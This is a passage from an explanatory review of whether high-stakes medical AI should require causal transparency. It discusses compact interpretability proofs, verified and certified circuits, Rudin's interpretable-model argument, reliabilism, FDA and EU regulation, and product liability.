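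The results cover only two small models and one task, so they do not show that correction is impossible. Konrad and colleagues cite a similar result from benchmarks for steering language models, where prompting and further training worked better than methods based on sparse features. Basu and colleagues also propose using the probe as a separate monitor that refers suspicious cases to a person. This could be useful even if nobody can steer the model, but a hospital would first need to check that the probe works on messages from a single source.

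### Shorter proofs from a known mechanism

The strongest evidence that understanding a mechanism can help with verification comes from a much simpler network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 copies of a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with only one layer to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the copies were right 99.92 per cent of the time.

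The researchers found a simple mechanism in which the network gives more attention to larger numbers and copies the number that receives the most. A number receives about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by 1. If the input is 5, 10, 20 and 21, the number 21 receives about 77 per cent of the attention and 20 receives nearly all the rest.

Running the network on all 64⁴ inputs (about 16.8 million) proves its exact accuracy, but this quickly becomes impractical for longer lists or larger vocabularies. The researchers therefore used what they had learned about the mechanism to write proofs that cover many inputs at once. They measured a proof's length by the computation needed to check it.

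| What the proof uses | Operations, roughly | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the mechanism | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| The network's separate paths | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also the link between a number's size and its attention | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder estimates of error | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof requires about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than 5 percentage points lower. It depends on showing that if the network is right on certain simpler lists, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the lists they stand for. The third proof groups small numbers together, since the network gives them little attention. This reduces the computation by another factor of 16, but the guarantee falls to 70 per cent, although the network's accuracy is unchanged.

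Shorter proofs guarantee less accuracy because they replace parts of the network with a simplified description and use worst-case bounds for whatever the description omits. Suppose ten parts each add an error between −1 and 1. If the errors are independent and evenly spread, their total will usually be within about 2 of zero, but a proof that includes no information about how they combine must allow for a total of 10 in either direction. In some of the proofs, errors like these accumulated until the guaranteed accuracy was practically zero. Gross and colleagues regard this as a central obstacle for larger networks, where there may be no short explanation of why the errors cancel.

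These proofs avoid some of the difficulties with uniqueness and faithfulness. The mathematical argument holds for any network of this design, so if the researchers' account of the network is wrong, the guarantee is weaker but still true. Two rival accounts can both produce valid proofs, and a verifier can use whichever gives the better bound. The bound also provides a measure of faithfulness, because among proofs of similar length it tended to be tighter when the simplified description was closer to the network's weights.

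The network had only one layer and lacked several standard components of language models. The researchers could not find a much shorter way to verify the copying step, and they say the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights. The task was also much easier to specify than most of a hospital's requirements.

### Circuits with guarantees

Researchers usually measure a circuit's faithfulness on a sample of inputs and replacement activations. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* extends formal verification to circuits, so that a proof covers every input in one continuous range and every replacement activation in another. For the classifier that reports disease when a + b exceeds 3.5, with b normally equal to 3, an engineer could prove that the circuit containing only a gives the right verdict for every replacement of b above 2.5 and up to 3.5. She would then know exactly which choices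 of replacement her result depends on. The framework also provides several guarantees that a circuit contains no unnecessary parts.

These proofs rely on neural network verifiers and have the same limits. The verifiers still fail on many problems involving transformers far smaller than any large language model. The engineer must also choose a range of inputs that includes the images she cares about.

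*Certified Circuits* offers a different guarantee, that limited changes to the dataset would not alter the circuit found. The method certifies this by repeating circuit discovery with 1,000 random deletions. In tests on image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the average overlap between circuits was 0.973 across 40 random seeds and 100 types of object, and it stayed above 0.95 even for the least stable types. This largely removes the variation between runs, at least for these classifiers, but the method could still return the same incomplete circuit every time. If every photograph in the dataset came from one camera, for example, a certified circuit could omit a part of the network that responds only to photographs from another camera.

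## Whether high-stakes use should require causal transparency

Hospitals can buy opaque networks today, but the methods for showing what causes a network's outputs are incomplete or work only for some kinds of model. Regulators therefore have to decide whether to require causal transparency or accept other evidence that a network is safe.

### The case for readable models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should make high-stakes models interpretable from the start instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. She usually uses "interpretable" to mean that a model has a restricted form, such as a short list of rules, although she thinks the right restriction depends on the field.

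Her main example comes from criminal justice. US courts use a commercial score called COMPAS, which draws on more than 130 factors, to estimate whether a person will be arrested again after release. From records in Broward County, Florida, an algorithm called CORELS produced this alternative:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
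- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The resulting rule list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, and a defendant can check it in seconds. Checking matters because clerks make typing errors. If each of 130 entries has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, about 73 per cent of forms would contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

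The comparison between COMPAS and a short list of rules is weaker evidence about deep networks than it may appear. As Rudin points out, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and its documentation suggests that people could read it if the company published it. COMPAS is opaque because it is secret, so the comparison is a good argument against secrecy and needless complexity, but it does not show that a short list of rules could replace a network that reads X-rays.

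Rudin's two legal proposals are milder than her paper's title suggests. The first would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The second would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She concedes that the ban could discourage companies from building useful models if regulators applied it too broadly.

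### The case for evidence without a mechanism

A common argument against requiring causal transparency is that doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers are still unsure how lithium stabilises mood. Plausible mechanisms have also misled doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would prevent recurrence, until trials showed that less drastic surgery worked as well. If doctors accept a drug because it works, the argument goes, they should accept a network for the same reason. Rejecting the more accurate of two models because nobody can explain how it works would leave some patients undiagnosed.

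Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a general version of this view called computational reliabilism. It holds that a doctor is justified in believing an algorithm's result if the algorithm gives trustworthy results most of the time. They list four kinds of evidence for this:

- **Verification and validation.** Developers compare the algorithm's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
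- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers test whether a result reflects the model's core features or is an artefact of how they built it.
- **Track record.** The methods behind the algorithm have a history of success or failure.
- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge whether the results make sense.

Durán and Jongsma doubt that transparency solves the problem of opacity, because the tool that makes an opaque algorithm readable is usually another algorithm that needs its own justification. This is a fair objection to heatmaps and surrogate models, but not to the CORELS list, which a person can read without a second algorithm. Durán and Jongsma also say that reliability does not require transparency, but later call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing an algorithm's reliability. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021)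 ask them to clarify this inconsistency.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar practical conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, arguing that current explanation methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients and favouring thorough validation. The trials of heatmaps with clinicians mostly support their argument. Ghassemi does see a use for explanations in auditing and monitoring systems, according to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report of one of her talks. The audit of melanoma classifiers with generated images is a good example.

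In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2019) argues that the main obstacle to using a deep network to understand a phenomenon, such as a disease, is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's opacity. She calls this lack of evidence link uncertainty. For a network that classifies moles by their appearance, extensive research on what melanomas look like can provide the evidence. No such research supported the network that predicted beer drinking from knee X-rays, and a complete map of its circuits would not have supplied the missing evidence. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, summarises Sullivan's view as holding that, until researchers reduce the uncertainty, such a model shows only how the phenomenon might work.

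Sullivan's position gives less support to opaque medical models than it first seems to. In later work, Sullivan says that what matters is the higher-level features a model relies on, not its inner details. But a hospital with a causally opaque network may not know what those features are. Decades of research on lung lesions are irrelevant to the mark model, and a hospital that had bought that model could not tell from the test score that it had done so. Sullivan's *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* also argues that greater inductive risk, meaning worse consequences if researchers accept a wrong conclusion, calls for both stricter external validation and more internal transparency.

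### Authorising a use instead of a model

Konrad and colleagues value evidence about a network's internals but object to making it the decisive test for deployment. They compare AI with surgery, where nobody requires a theory of what happens in a surgeon's brain. A surgeon may operate because she has passed examinations and supervised practice, others monitor her results, and she can be sued or lose her licence.

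For AI, they would authorise a particular use in a particular setting, since the same model can do well on one task and badly on a similar one. Internal evidence would be one of four sources, alongside tests of behaviour, independent review, and advice from experts and the people affected. Each use would also need six properties:

- **Scope.** The authorisation specifies the tasks and setting it covers.
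- **Independent checks.** Someone can verify the outputs without relying on the developer's own account.
- **Monitoring.** The organisation looks for failures and changes in performance after release.
- **Accountability.** A named organisation or person is responsible.
- **Contestability.** People affected can obtain reasons and appeal.
- **Revocation.** Stated events trigger a procedure for restricting or withdrawing the system.

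Each property scores 1 if it is present and well documented, and 0 otherwise. The overall score is the lowest of the six, so an excellent trial cannot compensate for a lack of monitoring.

This scheme would give some protection against the mark model even if nobody found the mark, because an authorisation for the first hospital would not extend to the second. It would do less to protect a small group of patients at the first hospital whose scanner left the mark at random, because the model's errors on them would hardly affect the overall figures.

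Konrad and colleagues also rate the institutions that already govern high-stakes decisions in five fields. They describe the ratings as illustrative.

| Field | Scope | Checks | Monitoring | Accountability | Contestability | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | High | High | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
| Credit | High | Medium | Low | High | High | Medium |
| Employment | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
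| Autonomous systems and infrastructure | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Criminal justice | Medium | Low | Low | High | Low | Low |

Each of the five fields has at least one low rating. If "low" counts as 0, no deployment in any of them could pass unless the organisation behind it did more than existing institutions ensure. The scheme is therefore demanding, even though it does not require transparency.

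### Whether hospitals have the alternative evidence

The case for validation over transparency assumes that somebody carries out the validation, and in medicine the evidence on this is discouraging. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 692 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in which the documents for 62 devices (9.0 per cent) contained a prospective study for surveillance after release. The other devices may still be monitored, since the figure covers only what the documents contained. Elsewhere, they describe nine per cent of devices as having a surveillance plan, which is less than a study.

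Other reviews also found gaps in the public evidence for FDA-cleared devices. Applied Radiology's *Gaps in Clinical Data for FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reports a study of 903 devices, which found that 55.9 per cent had publicly available data on clinical performance when the FDA cleared them. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers devices cleared up to July 2023. For most of these, neither the public summary nor a journal article gave the study's design or timing, and most of the rest relied on retrospective observational studies. Companies may have given the FDA evidence that these summaries omit, but a hospital cannot use that evidence to choose between products without seeing it.

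The same study found that 5.2 per cent of the devices had reported adverse events after release and 5.8 per cent had been recalled, both lower than the rates for comparable devices without AI. These figures offer limited reassurance because the reporting system cannot detect the relevant harms. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the FDA's database of adverse events and found that it does not record risks from unrepresentative training or validation data. If a network misses a tumour because of a shortcut, the doctor sees an ordinary missed diagnosis and may have no reason to report a faulty device.

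These findings mean that a hospital cannot assume an opaque device on the market has the kind of evidence that defenders of such devices would accept in place of transparency. They do not show that a transparency rule would work better.

### Whether the drug analogy survives new conditions

Véliz and colleagues object to comparing algorithms with drugs because aspirin's mechanism stays constant, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data. But if developers don't change a network's weights after training, its mechanism stays constant too. Drugs can also stop working when conditions change, as antibiotics do when bacteria become resistant.

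A more lasting difference is that drugs act on human bodies, which are broadly similar from one hospital to another, while networks act on images and records, which also reflect scanners, admission policies and staff habits. The pneumonia network did worse on images from Indiana even though neither the network nor, presumably, the disease had changed. Unlike batches of aspirin, which all contain the same molecule, two copies of a network that differ only in their random seed can make mistakes on different patients. A trial of one version is therefore only limited evidence about an updated one.

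The analogy would still hold if developers tested each version in each new setting, but this takes many cases. By the earlier 3/n rule, a hospital needs about 3,000 cases without a failure to show that serious errors occur in no more than 0.1 per cent of cases. If 100 hospitals each tested two updates a year to that standard, they would need 600,000 cases annually, all with confirmed diagnoses. If the limit were 1 per cent, they would need 60,000.

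Some failures may not show up even in a large set of hospital records. Véliz and colleagues imagine a toxic factory that raises the rate of severe cancer in one postcode. A network learns to diagnose severe cancer whenever a scan from that postcode is unclear. The factory then closes, and the network begins to overdiagnose. Surgeons remove tumours that would never have become dangerous, but this does not show up in the records because nobody can observe how a removed tumour would have developed. Véliz and colleagues say that only a randomised trial could expose the overtreatment.

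This example supports both sides. A trial would reveal the problem even if no one understood the network. But if doctors knew that the network used postcodes, and why, they could predict the failure as soon as the factory closed, before any unnecessary operations. They would still have to connect the closure with the model, so transparency would not guarantee that they predicted the failure.

The asthma case is a stronger argument for transparency. The pneumonia models' forecasts were accurate for asthmatic patients who received the usual care, so testing the forecasts would not have revealed a problem. The danger lay in using the forecasts to decide who should receive that care. Researchers who could read the rule recognised this without a trial that put patients at risk.

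Reliabilism has a related weakness, which philosophers call the generality problem. A method is reliable only for some set of cases, and people can choose the set in different ways. The mark model is reliable for patients at the first hospital but not for those at the second. Durán and Jongsma recognise that reliability varies between institutions, and cite the example of Watson for Oncology, a system that recommends cancer treatments. However, they do not specify in their definition which patients should count when a doctor asks whether to believe a particular result.

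In their study of black hole imaging, Doboszewski and Elder set a clearer condition, which is that astronomers should trust opaque methods only where other methods independently check the results. Where such checks exist, Doboszewski and Elder see little need for interpretable models. Medicine can sometimes meet this condition, for instance when a biopsy confirms that a suspicious area is cancer. This is harder when the model's advice changes the treatment, because doctors then can't see what would have happened otherwise.

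### Whether readable models are less accurate

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretability necessarily reduces accuracy. Her claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as age and number of prior offences. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms her team compared differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results led the team to correct errors in the data and discover false assumptions about how it had arisen, which improved predictions significantly. The most accurate models they found were sparse.

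For images, she claims only that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. Results from the concept models fit this more cautious claim. Concept bottleneck models matched an ordinary network on knee X-rays but not on bird photographs, and C2BM could perform well without important concepts, apparently because information bypassed its graph. Readable models therefore seem to lose little accuracy where experts can list what matters. Elsewhere, a model may match an opaque network by remaining partly opaque.

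How much accuracy a hospital should give up depends on how likely the opaque model is to have a hidden fault. Suppose a readable model is right for 93 per cent of patients everywhere. At a new hospital, an opaque model will be right for 95 per cent if it responds to the lesion and 50 per cent if it responds to the scanner mark. If q is the probability that it responds to the mark, its expected accuracy there is

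95 − 45q per cent.

This is below 93 per cent if q exceeds 2/45, or about 4.4 per cent. A buyer who cannot rule out a one-in-20 chance of such a shortcut should therefore prefer the readable model. A local test would change the calculation, because the mark model would fail it badly, so a readable model is most valuable to hospitals that cannot test thoroughly for themselves.

The example also shows a gap in Rudin's proposed ban, which applies only if a readable model performs equally well. On test data from the first hospital, the mark model scores 95 per cent and the readable model 93, so the hospital could legally buy the mark model. To prevent this, a regulator would have to require a comparison on data from other hospitals.

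### Whether a clinician must be able to contest one decision

A doctor often knows something about a patient that is missing from the data. Rudin argues that black-box models make it very hard to combine such knowledge with the model's score. For instance, the COMPAS recidivism score does not depend on how serious the current crime is, and she suspects that many judges do not know this.

Suppose a model estimates from a scan that a patient has a 20 per cent risk of a disease, and the doctor notices a symptom that is four times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. If the model has not already taken the symptom into account, the odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, so the risk is 50 per cent. If it has, perhaps through a related sign on the scan, the risk is still 20 per cent. The doctor can't tell from the model's average accuracy which figure to use. Statisticians could work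 out the answer for a common symptom from past patients with similar estimates, but for an unusual one the doctor needs to know what the estimate already includes. This need seems to be the best argument for transparency about individual decisions.

Durán and Jongsma agree that a justified belief does not by itself justify an action. If a reliable algorithm warns that a premature baby may develop a dangerous infection, two doctors can both accept the prediction and still act differently. One may give antibiotics immediately, while the other waits for symptoms because of the drugs' side effects. Durán and Jongsma conclude that doctors need to discuss the options with patients but do not need to explain the algorithm.

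Véliz and colleagues reply that an algorithm's advice may already contain such value judgements. A patient who receives a recommendation for chemotherapy may have no way to find out how it weighs pain against a longer life. Suppose a system scores each treatment by the years of life it adds, minus w for every month of severe side effects:

| Treatment | Years added | Months of side effects | Score if w = 0.05 | Score if w = 0.2 |
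|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 10 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

The system recommends A with the first value of w and B with the second. Durán and Jongsma suggest that systems should offer a ranking of suitable treatments with their risks. The ranking alone would still depend on w, but a patient who sees the years and months separately can weigh them herself. She can do this without knowing how a network predicted either number, so contesting a recommendation in this way does not require causal transparency.

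Contesting a prediction can be harder than correcting the data behind it. Staff can fix a wrong age in a record and run the model again. But if a patient suspects that the network mistook something else on her scan for disease, staff would have to identify that feature and find a way to remove it before rerunning the model. A second doctor or another test could still overturn the diagnosis and protect this patient, but the hospital would not learn what caused the mistake or who else it might affect.

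Durán and Jongsma also argue that doctors can take responsibility for opaque algorithms because they already do so for MRI scanners whose workings they cannot fully explain. The comparison is imperfect. Engineers understand how a scanner turns a signal into an image, and a hospital can call on them when something goes wrong, but there may be nobody who understands a deep network in the same way.

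### What the rules require

The main US and EU rules on medical AI, credit decisions and product liability call for evidence of performance, documentation, human oversight or reasons for decisions, but none requires a developer to show a network's internal causal structure.

In the United States, a maker can usually get a medical AI device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that applications for AI-enabled devices describe the model, its data, its performance and any plan for monitoring it. A hospital could learn a good deal from this information about how the developer built and tested a network, but not which features produced a particular diagnosis.

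The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support comes closer to requiring transparency. Konrad and colleagues report that one of its criteria is whether a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software. But this is one of several conditions for exempting software from regulation as a medical device, and software that analyses medical images does not qualify for the exemption. A network that analyses X-rays therefore goes through device review, which does not require its developer to meet this condition.

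Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and monitor their systems after release. They must also make each system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and apply that output appropriately. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, and to override it. A provider could plausibly meet these duties with clear instructions, accuracy figures and warnings, without explaining how the network reaches its answers. The duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

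EU data protection law also restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Rudin objects that it is unclear whether any explanation an organisation gives for such a decision must be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require lenders to give specific reasons when they reject a credit application. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in a circular that this requirement also applies to lenders that use black-box algorithms. Konrad and colleagues note that the bureau later withdrew the circular as guidance, but the requirement to give reasons remains in the Act and the regulation.

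Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender's stated reasons for denying credit must describe factors it actually considered, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" can be enough. A lender can often find such reasons by changing named inputs and running the model again. An X-ray network's inputs are pixels, so the closest equivalent would be a highlighted region of the image, which would have all the weaknesses of heatmaps.

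Opacity can also make it harder for an injured patient to get compensation. She must generally prove that somebody was at fault or that a product was defective, and that this caused her injury. In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) examine how an expert could do this for accidents involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools. Even assuming that the defendant cooperates and hands over documentation, training data and logs, they find that the systems' opacity, unpredictability, continued learning and reliance on correlations could make causation very difficult to prove. They recommend easing the burden of proof on victims.

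The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive eases the burden of proof for people harmed by products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume that the product was defective, that the defect caused the harm, or both, as long as the claimant shows that this is likely. The producer can rebut the presumption. A patient harmed by a medical neural network would not have to trace the error through the network, but she would still need some evidence that the network was probably at fault, such as a pattern of similar mistakes.

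This rule makes the producer bear more of the consequences of opacity. Rudin objects that companies profit from black boxes without necessarily being responsible for the quality of individual predictions. A company that must rebut a presumption has a reason to find out how its network reaches decisions, even though no law requires it to. But that incentive works only if patients sue, and a patient whose scan a network misread may never learn that the network was involved.
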